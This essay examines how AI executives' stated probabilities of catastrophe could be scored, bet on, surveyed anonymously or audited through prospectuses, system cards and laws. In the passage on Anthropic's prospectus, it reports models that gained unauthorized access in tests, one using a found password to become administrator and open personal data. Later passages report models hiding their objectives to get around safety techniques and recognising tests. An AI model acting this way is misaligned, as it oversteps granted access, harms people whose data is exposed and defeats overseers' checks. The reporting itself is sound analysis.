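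These are small sums for the head of an AI company. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Dario Amodei's holding at 240,637,980 shares on 30 September 2026, worth $14.2 billion at the price investors had paid that spring. Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading, 19 November, at $97.17 (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026), which made his holding worth about $23 billion, less whatever he had sold in the offering. If the share price moves by a hundredth of a cent, his wealth changes by about as much as the expected cost of shading.

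Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that the seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their personal equity to philanthropy. If Amodei cares only about the fifth he would keep, the break-even change in the share price rises to a twentieth of a cent. Nobody knows whether repeating his 25% estimate would lower the price at all, since investors may have already heard it. But a 0.1% fall would take about $23 million off his holding, a thousand times the expected cost of shading.

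### No survivors to settle the account

If humanity dies out, nobody is left to collect a penalty, so the forecaster never pays the 0.5625 or the 0.81 in the table. The only Brier penalty he can ever pay is the one for an event that didn't happen, r², which is smallest when r is zero. An executive who cared only about his payment should therefore report a 0% chance of extinction, whatever he believed.

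After a lesser catastrophe, survivors could still pay what was owed, but perhaps not for decades. At 3% interest, $22,500 due in 2100 is worth about $2,500 today, and most of today's chief executives won't live to pay it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes."

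### Scoring only the near-term questions

An organizer could score only the questions that resolve soon. The executive would give probabilities for, say, 20 events by the end of 2028 and for a catastrophe by 2100. In early 2029, the organizer would publish the executive's average score on the 20. Public forecasting websites already score volunteers. GJ Open, for example, ranks them by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

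This would expose an executive who keeps predicting alarming events that don't happen. But he could answer the 20 scored questions honestly and lie about the catastrophe. Early indicators don't prevent this. The executive who gave a 14% chance that an AI system would seize money or computing power by 2030 put the risk of catastrophe at 43% if it did and 16% if it didn't, or 20% overall. The organizer can eventually score only the 14%. If the executive reports that number truthfully but lowers the other two to 20% and 8%, his overall figure falls below 10% and his score stays the same.

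A chief executive can also make some of his forecasts come true. If he predicts that his company will release a new model by June, he can release it by then. The organizer would have to choose events outside his control.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts in place of the missing outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate. The organizer pays each forecaster more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. Everyone can be paid as soon as both teams finish, even if the question is about extinction.

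A forecaster can be paid for correctly guessing another team's answer. If he expects that team to work hard and aim for accuracy, his best guess is usually his own best estimate of the truth, because the most accurate answer is a natural meeting point for people who can't talk to each other. Scott Alexander makes this argument in *Mantic Monday 11/15*.

Forecasters can also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, or all say 500 million after careful modeling, and in both cases nobody gains by changing his answer alone. But if two of them know that the third always does the work, they have to do it too to win.

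Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three ways to win $100: being close to the actual outcomes, being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or being drawn at random.

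| Basis for the prize | Median error |
|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 |
| Random draw | −0.34 |

Lower numbers are better, and zero is the average error of the random-draw group. People who tried to match the superforecasters were practically as accurate as people who tried to match reality, but did slightly worse on a second measure that also covered how they judged their own uncertainty.

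In the second study, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many American lives each of 13 policies against COVID-19 would save. No one could check most of these answers, because the policies were hypothetical. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But forecasters can agree and still be wrong. Their combined median forecast for American COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000.

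The main difficulty is that an executive may expect the other forecasters to disagree with him. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster who thinks the others are biased has a reason to misreport, but reply that people with strong records probably won't be biased. That is less reassuring about AI, where experts and superforecasters with strong records gave very different probabilities of extinction. The researchers also worry that private information will go unused, because a forecaster gains nothing by using a fact the other team doesn't have. They suggest large teams, so that someone on the other team will probably find the fact too, but an outsider is unlikely to find the test results of an unreleased model.

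Their mathematical model shows how the reward could make things worse. The forecaster wants to be close both to the truth and to the other team. Let w be the weight he puts on matching the other team. If he believes the risk is b and expects the others to say m, he will report

(1 − w)b + wm.

In the model, b and m are the same, so he tells the truth. But an executive who believes 25% and expects the others to say 3% would report 14% if he gave both aims equal weight. If a larger prize raised w to 90%, he would report about 5%. So paying him more would make his answer less honest.

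### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, published a scoring method that he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent answers a question and predicts what share of the other respondents will give each answer. The organizer then gives a high score to answers that turn out more common than people predicted:

score = log(actual share ÷ average predicted share).

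The average prediction is a geometric mean. Respondents also receive a second score for accurately predicting the share of people who give each answer. Suppose 200 senior employees of AI companies say whether they put the chance of extinction above 10%. They all predict that 20% will say yes, but 40% do. Everyone who said yes scores ln(40/20), or 0.69, and everyone who said no scores ln(60/80), or −0.29.

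The method relies on people treating their own opinions as evidence about other people's. A worried employee usually expects more of her colleagues to be worried than a relaxed employee does. She therefore thinks the group as a whole will underestimate the number of yes answers, and expects the best score from saying yes. By the same reasoning, a relaxed employee expects the best score from saying no.

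The serum can handle questions about extinction because the organizer never needs to know what happens to humanity. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which the serum made people more honest in online surveys. But Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members share the same background assumptions, and honesty is the best strategy only for someone who expects the others to be honest too. If worried employees expect each other to say no, the proof no longer applies.

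With only six chief executives, one changed answer would move the share of yes answers by 17 percentage points. The scores also can't identify a liar, because everyone who says yes receives the same 0.69, whether or not they mean it.

### Bets paid in advance

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after it does, but the other side can pay him in advance. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has warned about AI for decades. Caplan (2017) announced that he had just paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030.

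Caplan gives the full terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth. If either man dies first, his heirs take over his side. Caplan wrote that he would gladly have bet at the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he couldn't collect if the world ended, whatever the cause.

The largest repayment that someone should accept reveals his probability. He receives $100 whatever happens, and repays R only if the world survives, which he thinks has a probability of 1 − p. Ignoring interest, he breaks even when

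100 = (1 − p)R, so R = 100 ÷ (1 − p).

| Chance he gives the end of the world | Largest repayment for $100 now |
|---|---|
| 1% | $101 |
| 10% | $111 |
| 25% | $133 |
| 50% | $200 |

By this reckoning, Yudkowsky gave the end of the world at least a 50% chance. But the bet lasts 13 years, long enough for interest to matter. Caplan called it mainly a bet that interest rates, after inflation, would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could have doubled his money by investing it elsewhere. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed at 2% above inflation, the bet implies that he put the probability at 35% or more. If he would have had to pay 5.5%, we can infer almost nothing about his beliefs from the bet.

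A shorter bet gives clearer evidence. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Caplan paid $250 to Greg Colburn, who will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same date in 2030. That is less than four years away, so at 2% interest Colburn should believe there is at least a 46% chance that the world will end by then. Still, someone might risk a few hundred dollars just to make a point.

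Caplan adds that nobody else had tried to make this bet with him since 2017, and that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy his last years. He thinks people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow this way. That may be true of someone who expects the end by 2030, but a person who puts the risk at 10% over ten years should accept only about one extra percentage point of interest a year. Such a person has no good reason to borrow heavily, so not doing it isn't evidence of insincerity.

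An executive's critics could use a prepaid bet to catch him exaggerating. If he claims a 25% chance of extinction by a certain date, an optimist can offer him $10 million now in return for $13.3 million if humanity survives. Leaving interest aside, he would expect to lose about $3 million by accepting if he really believed the chance was 2%, and refusing might embarrass him.

The bet is much less useful against an executive who hides his fear. If he believes 25% but says 2% in public, he would expect to gain $1 million by accepting $10 million now for $12 million later. But he can decline, as someone who believed 2% would. A prepaid bet can therefore test the theory that executives exaggerate for marketing, but it is little help in testing Jacob Coxon's claim that they tone down their fears.

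An honest executive might have to refuse a bet on extinction by 2040. Amodei could believe his 25% estimate and still expect to lose, because the estimate covers more than extinction and has no date. An executive with $23 billion in shares could accept the bet without believing their own stated probability, because they could afford to lose $3 million for the publicity.

### Anonymous answers

An organizer can remove some of the reasons for lying, instead of rewarding honesty, by asking executives for their probabilities in confidence and publishing the answers without names. This protects executives from investors who might punish a high figure and colleagues who might mock a low one.

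People sometimes admit awkward things in anonymous surveys. After the COVID-19 study, Karger and colleagues asked their forecasters anonymously whether they had always reported their true beliefs. Of the 19 who completed the survey, seven said they sometimes hadn't, though their reports differed from their beliefs by only about 15% on average. The forecasters weren't also surveyed by name, so we can't tell whether anonymity made them more candid.

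Respondents may not trust the organizer to keep their names secret, but a coin toss can hide their individual views even from the organizer. Each of 200 employees secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads say yes, and those who get tails say truthfully whether they put the risk above 10%. If 140 say yes, about 100 of them said it because they got heads. The other 40 came from the 100 or so people who answered truthfully, so about 40% of the staff put the risk above 10%. Nobody can tell whether a particular employee's yes was sincere. With only six executives, though, an unusual number of heads could easily distort the estimate.

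The public can no longer trace how one person's beliefs change. If one executive's estimate falls from 25% to 5% while another's rises from 5% to 25%, the published list stays the same even though both have changed their minds. The expert panel LEAP has the same limitation.

An organizer could give each respondent a permanent number and publish a separate series of answers for each. Readers would then learn, for example, that respondent 4 went from 10% to 30% in March. But publishing more about each executive weakens his anonymity. In a group this small, readers might easily guess who respondent 4 is, particularly if only one company had a serious accident that month.

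### What could work for a named chief executive

A chief executive who answers under his own name knows that investors will read the answer, and he can consult his lawyers first. They have little reason to recommend a number that shareholders could later quote in a lawsuit. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a message that listed losing control of powerful AI systems among his concerns. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe, but it quotes no probability. The company's share prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

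Near-term questions are the most practical choice for an AI executive. Money would hardly matter to him, but he might care about his public forecasting record. The questions should concern the whole industry, because his lawyers would probably forbid him to give probabilities of accidents at his own company. Listeners would learn whether he understands where AI is going, which would make it harder for him to claim later that an event had surprised him. The answers still wouldn't prove that he believes his long-term probability of catastrophe.

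An executive who wants to show that he isn't exaggerating could also make a prepaid bet on extinction by a fixed date. He would have to stake enough that losing it would matter to him, perhaps a tenth of his fortune, and set aside shares as security to guarantee repayment.

The other methods are better suited to people other than executives. Reciprocal scoring could encourage independent forecasters to estimate the risk carefully, but an executive paid this way would be predicting the forecasters' opinions instead of giving his own. The Bayesian truth serum could help in an anonymous survey of several hundred senior employees. If far more of them gave high probabilities than their leaders' public remarks suggest, Coxon's accusation would look more plausible, though nobody could tell which leader it applied to.

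## Written records that can be audited

An executive risks more by giving a false probability in a share prospectus than on a podcast, where he risks little more than embarrassment. A company that offers shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The chief executive, the finance chief and most of the directors must sign it, and investors can sue them over false statements in it. In September 2026 an article on the website The State of AI said existential risk had until then been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", and noted that the company would soon have to describe its risks in such a filing.

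### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its registration statement (Form S-1) on 26 October 2026. Of its 335 pages, 93 describe risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many risks. But Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that no other company in modern history has gone to such "existential extremes". By Mills' count, Anthropic's risk section has about 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600.

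In the most quoted passage, Anthropic discusses concerns that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It considers this particularly likely if people misuse or weaponize the systems, or give them a high degree of autonomy. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company acknowledges the concern exists "within our organization".

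Anthropic doesn't appear to have given a probability in the prospectus. Nolan, Mills and CBS News quote no figure from it, though Nolan compares the warning with Dario Amodei's old range of 10% to 25%. Reporters would surely have mentioned a stated chance of human extinction.

The prospectus also differs from Amodei's interviews in whose belief it describes. When he told an audience in 2025 that the risk was 25%, he was giving his own estimate. In the prospectus, his company reports that a concern exists, which is true if a few employees have it. Evan Hubinger's September post would be enough. Amodei could honestly sign that statement whether he put the risk at 0.1% or 40%.

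Like his CNN interview, the prospectus makes the danger conditional on inadequate safeguards but doesn't state how likely Anthropic thinks that condition is. It does include some hints. Anthropic warns that the abilities of its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The Korean news site OhmyNews' *“AI 위험해도 계속 개발” 무책임한 앤트로픽 투자보고서* points out that Anthropic also wrote that its measures against misuse "are incomplete", rather than "may be".

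Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", though most journalists found the warnings extreme. He pointed to the passive voice in its few remarks on existential risk, and noted that the company mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

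Mowshowitz compared Anthropic's language with what its own people say elsewhere, which is more useful for judging sincerity than the journalists' comparison with other companies that sell shares. Hubinger had written in September that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", which is much blunter than a warning about systems without enough safeguards. Still, the company's lawyers may have softened the warning without anyone there changing their beliefs.

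The number of pages a company devotes to risk is a poor measure of how worried it is. In September, Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's IPO filing in which about 80 of 261 pages covered risks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). By October, the filing had 13 more pages on risks, but their share had fallen from 31% to 28%. Both versions included the phrase about existential risks.

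Now that its shares trade publicly, Anthropic must also publish annual reports with an updated list of risks, and readers will be able to compare the wording from year to year. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen found in *Lazy Prices* (2020) that when American companies reword their regular reports, their shares tend to do worse afterwards, and that changes in the risk section are especially informative. If the words "within our organization" disappear from a later report, readers should ask why.

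### Why companies leave out the numbers

The SEC requires companies to describe the main factors that make their shares risky, but it doesn't require probabilities. Companies rarely volunteer them even for ordinary risks. For example, Anthropic warned investors that it depends on a few large customers, but nobody would expect it to state the probability of losing one.

A general warning protects a company, which can later tell unhappy shareholders that it warned them, but a specific probability could be used against it. If a company wrote 5% and its directors' emails mentioned 20%, a shareholder's lawyer could show a jury both figures. In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits over their forecasts, but it excluded forecasts made in an initial public offering, so a prospectus like Anthropic's is one of the riskiest places to publish a probability.

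Investors may not want a stated probability of extinction. Trevor Noren, an investment researcher, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that the more immediate question was how misbehaving models affect the companies' ability to grow. Extinction would wipe out every other investment too, so its probability gives an investor little reason to prefer one share to another.

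Sincere and insincere executives both have these reasons to omit a number, so its absence from the prospectus is almost no evidence of what Amodei believes.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public earlier in 2026, and its securities filing included about 38 pages on risks. Reuters found that the filing was far more cautious about data centers in space and settlements on Mars than Elon Musk had recently been in public (*SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, 2026). Swift also describes frank disclosures about legal trouble over Grok, xAI's chatbot (*SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, 2026).

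If Mills is right that Anthropic was the first company to go so far, SpaceX gave investors no comparable warning about humanity's future, although Musk had put the risk at 10% to 20% for two years. This gap between his estimate and the company's disclosure looks worse than Anthropic's, but SpaceX also launches rockets and sells internet access, and its lawyers may have decided that extinction by AI was a danger to everyone rather than a particular risk of owning its shares. Readers can check whether SpaceX's warnings changed by comparing the original filing with later versions, beginning with *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June.

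OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with Sam Altman's statements. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported in June that the company had filed privately, which the SEC allows until shortly before a company starts marketing its shares. OpenAI then delayed the offering. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought it would be ready to go public in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026).

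### When an insincere opinion breaks the law

In 2015, the US Supreme Court explained when investors can sue over an opinion in a registration statement. The case concerned Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes. When it sold shares in 2005, it wrote that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued. They argued that the statement was wrong, but did not claim that Omnicare's managers had disbelieved it.

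The Court ruled that an honest opinion doesn't become an untrue statement of fact just because it is mistaken. But Justice Elena Kagan observed in the main opinion that anyone who says "we believe" asserts at least the fact that he holds the belief. If he doesn't hold it, investors can sue him for a false statement.

The Court also recognized that a sincere opinion can mislead, because investors expect a company to have some reasonable basis for it. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may be liable if it never asked a lawyer, or if it knew the government disagreed and kept quiet.

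The table applies these rules to an imaginary prospectus in which a company writes, "We believe the chance that our models cause a catastrophe by 2036 is below 1%."

| What the directors believed | What they had heard | Could investors win? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing relevant | Yes, because the company didn't hold the stated belief |
| Below 1% | Their own safety team's estimate was 10% | Possibly, because they left this out |
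| Below 1% | Nothing that contradicted them | No, even if the catastrophe happens |

To win on the first ground, an investor would have to prove what the directors believed, probably with internal messages or forecasts, but not that they meant to cheat her. She would also have to show that the statement was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it important. For uncertain events, courts consider both the probability and the size of the harm, so even a small chance of a catastrophe could be material.

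The possible damages are large compared with the penalties that forecasting contests can impose. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The law limits damages to the offering price, so these buyers could recover roughly that sum at most. They would recover far less unless the shares collapsed, and the company would not have to pay for losses it could prove had other causes. Investors must also sue within three years of the offering, so they would have to discover a false opinion about 2036 by late 2029.

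Anthropic's sentence about existential risk is much harder to challenge. It describes a concern and what AI might do, which is consistent with a risk of either 1% or 40%, so a plaintiff can't show that it is false by producing an email in which a director gives either number.

A prospectus is better evidence of what has gone wrong than of what its signatories expect to go wrong. Companies have a strong reason to disclose past incidents, because a vague warning can be misleading if what it warns of has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because it had repeated general warnings about privacy without mentioning that it had found a flaw exposing users' data. Anthropic reported that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. In one case a model found a password, used it to become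 an administrator and opened an individual's personal information.

### From "very low" to "low"

AI companies also assess danger in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. These come out several times a year, so they provide a series of dated ratings.

In an October 2025 report, Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own, against its makers' intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible" and gave reasons that outsiders could examine, including that the model didn't seem to have consistent dangerous goals and probably couldn't carry out complicated sabotage unnoticed.

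Anthropic's system cards rated a risk from the company's own product "very low" in July 2026 and "low" in September. Anthropic was about to sell shares, so its written statement that the risk had grown is more informative than a grave tone in an interview. But readers should check that both cards rate the same event before comparing the ratings.

The records also need to give the reason for a change, because a rating can rise without a new model behaving any worse. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also calls the possibility that models know they are being tested "a significant limitation". A company that trusted its tests less could sincerely raise its estimate even if the results were the same.

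The words don't show how much the estimate changed. If "very low" means below 0.1% and "low" means 0.1% to 1%, a change from "very low" to "low" could mean that the estimate rose from 0.09% to 0.11%, or from 0.001% to 0.9%, a 900-fold increase. The United Nations' climate panel deals with this by publishing a scale, on which "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. An AI company could do the same, though it would need much smaller numbers.

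A rating also covers only one model, while a p(doom) usually covers all the AI that any company might build. If a company releases ten models, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is about 5%. Rivals' models add to that risk. Amodei could therefore approve a rating of "low" for one model and still believe that AI as a whole has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe.

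### Proposals and laws that ask for estimates

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of superintelligence before building it. He told The Guardian that it wasn't enough for them to say they felt good about it. He hoped that if several companies agreed on the figure, governments would cooperate on safety.

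Tegmark calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb. Some of the bomb's designers had wondered whether it would set fire to the atmosphere. The estimate attributed to Compton is the most famous of its kind, but the record of it is unreliable. The Guardian reported that he approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. The writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, gave his limit as three in one million, which is nine times as high. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, later denied that anyone had calculated such a probability.

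In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three colleagues showed what part of a calculation might look like. They had weaker language models oversee stronger ones in games and measured how the overseer's chance of success fell as the gap in ability grew, using the Elo ratings that rank chess players. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger chess player wins about ten times as often as the weaker one, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in a debating game and 9% in a war game. Tegmark puts the Compton constant above 90%, but nobody knows whether games like these resemble the control of a real superintelligence.

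An executive who published such a calculation would still rely on guesses, but readers could see which guess he had changed, as they could with Growiec and Prettner's four steps.

The European Union comes closest to requiring estimates. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

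Companies that follow the safety chapter have to estimate the probability and severity of harm from several systemic risks, including humans losing control of a model. They also have to forecast when they will have a model that passes the next danger threshold they have set. They can give this forecast as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. They generally have to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

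These estimates are less useful to outsiders because a company can express a risk in words, such as "moderate", instead of numbers. It also sends its full reports to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets summaries at most, so the Office might see a detailed series of forecasts that nobody else can compare with the chief executive's interviews.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a clearer definition of the event. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's AI model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

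- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Disasters much smaller than extinction meet this definition. The largest developers have to publish how they assess such risks, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of models they use internally, but they don't have to give a probability.

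SB 53, however, prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The rule isn't limited to share offerings, so it might cover a remark on a podcast. But the fine is small for a company that has just raised $81 billion, and the attorney general would find it as hard as investors would to disprove a statement like "the odds are very low".

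### How an audit could work

No existing record combines a precise question, a named executive, regular dates and public access. The procedure below would combine all four, using questions from forecasting research. It would not require a new law, but executives would have to be willing to take part.

An independent group should write one question about catastrophe and put it to every executive in the same words. If executives wrote their own questions, one could truthfully answer 0.1% by choosing a very narrow event, such as the death of every human by 2030. If the group later rewords the question, it should ask both the old and new versions once.

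**2. Fixed dates.** Each executive answers in January and July, and the public record shows "declined" for anyone who doesn't. A company could postpone a test that might have alarming results until the day after the deadline. Choosing the day at random, with two days' notice, would make this harder. Executives should be free to add answers at any time, but not to replace scheduled ones.

**3. An independent keeper.** A university or a forecasting institute could store the answers, provided that no AI company pays for it or can dismiss it. An executive could still pressure the keeper by threatening to withdraw, so the keeper should publish its rules in advance and keep his old answers online if he does.

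An executive whose lawyers object to publication before a share sale could submit a sealed answer. His computer would turn a file containing the answer into a short code called a hash, and the keeper would publish only the code. A year later he would release the file, and anyone could confirm that it produced the same code. The file would also need to contain a long random string, because otherwise people could try every percentage from 0 to 100 until one produced the same code. He could cheat by sealing both 5% and 25% and later releasing whichever suited him, so the keeper should accept only one sealed answer per date.

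**4. Written reasons.** Each time an executive changes his answer, or keeps it after a major event, he writes down why. Lawyers could supply a reason that would fit any change, such as "developments across the industry", so the keeper should reject any reason that doesn't name an event, an argument or a test result. An executive who cites confidential results should deposit them with the keeper for later release.

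**5. The keeper logs the executive's other statements about the danger**, including interviews, testimony, prospectuses and system cards, with the exact words and original dates. The Future of Life Institute has compiled a similar record for whole companies. It contrasts Altman's early warnings with a 2025 essay in which he wrote that the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". But in November of that year, OpenAI wrote that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic, which a log of Altman's interviews alone would have missed.

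Such a log needs checking too. The institute labels a Fortune article about Musk's remarks in Riyadh as from 2025, though the link is dated October 2024. An executive could also evade the log by speaking to investors in private or letting a colleague reassure them. The keeper can ask companies for recordings of investor meetings, but it can't log informal conversations, such as those over dinner.

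The following record is invented. The question is how likely AI is to directly kill more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2040.

| Date | Answer | Recorded reason | Other statement since the last entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 16% | First answer | None |
| July 2027 | 10% | Four companies agreed to limit their training runs | Told investors the danger was falling |
| January 2028 | 10% | No major event | Told legislators he was "more worried than ever" |
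| July 2028 | Declined | Legal advice before a share sale | Told a podcast the risk was 5% |

His remark to investors agrees with his answer in July 2027. His remark to legislators is harder to reconcile with an unchanged 10%, and the keeper should ask whether he was talking about a different danger. The last row is the most suspicious. If legal advice kept him from answering the formal question, he should explain why it didn't keep him from giving a lower, less precise figure on a podcast.
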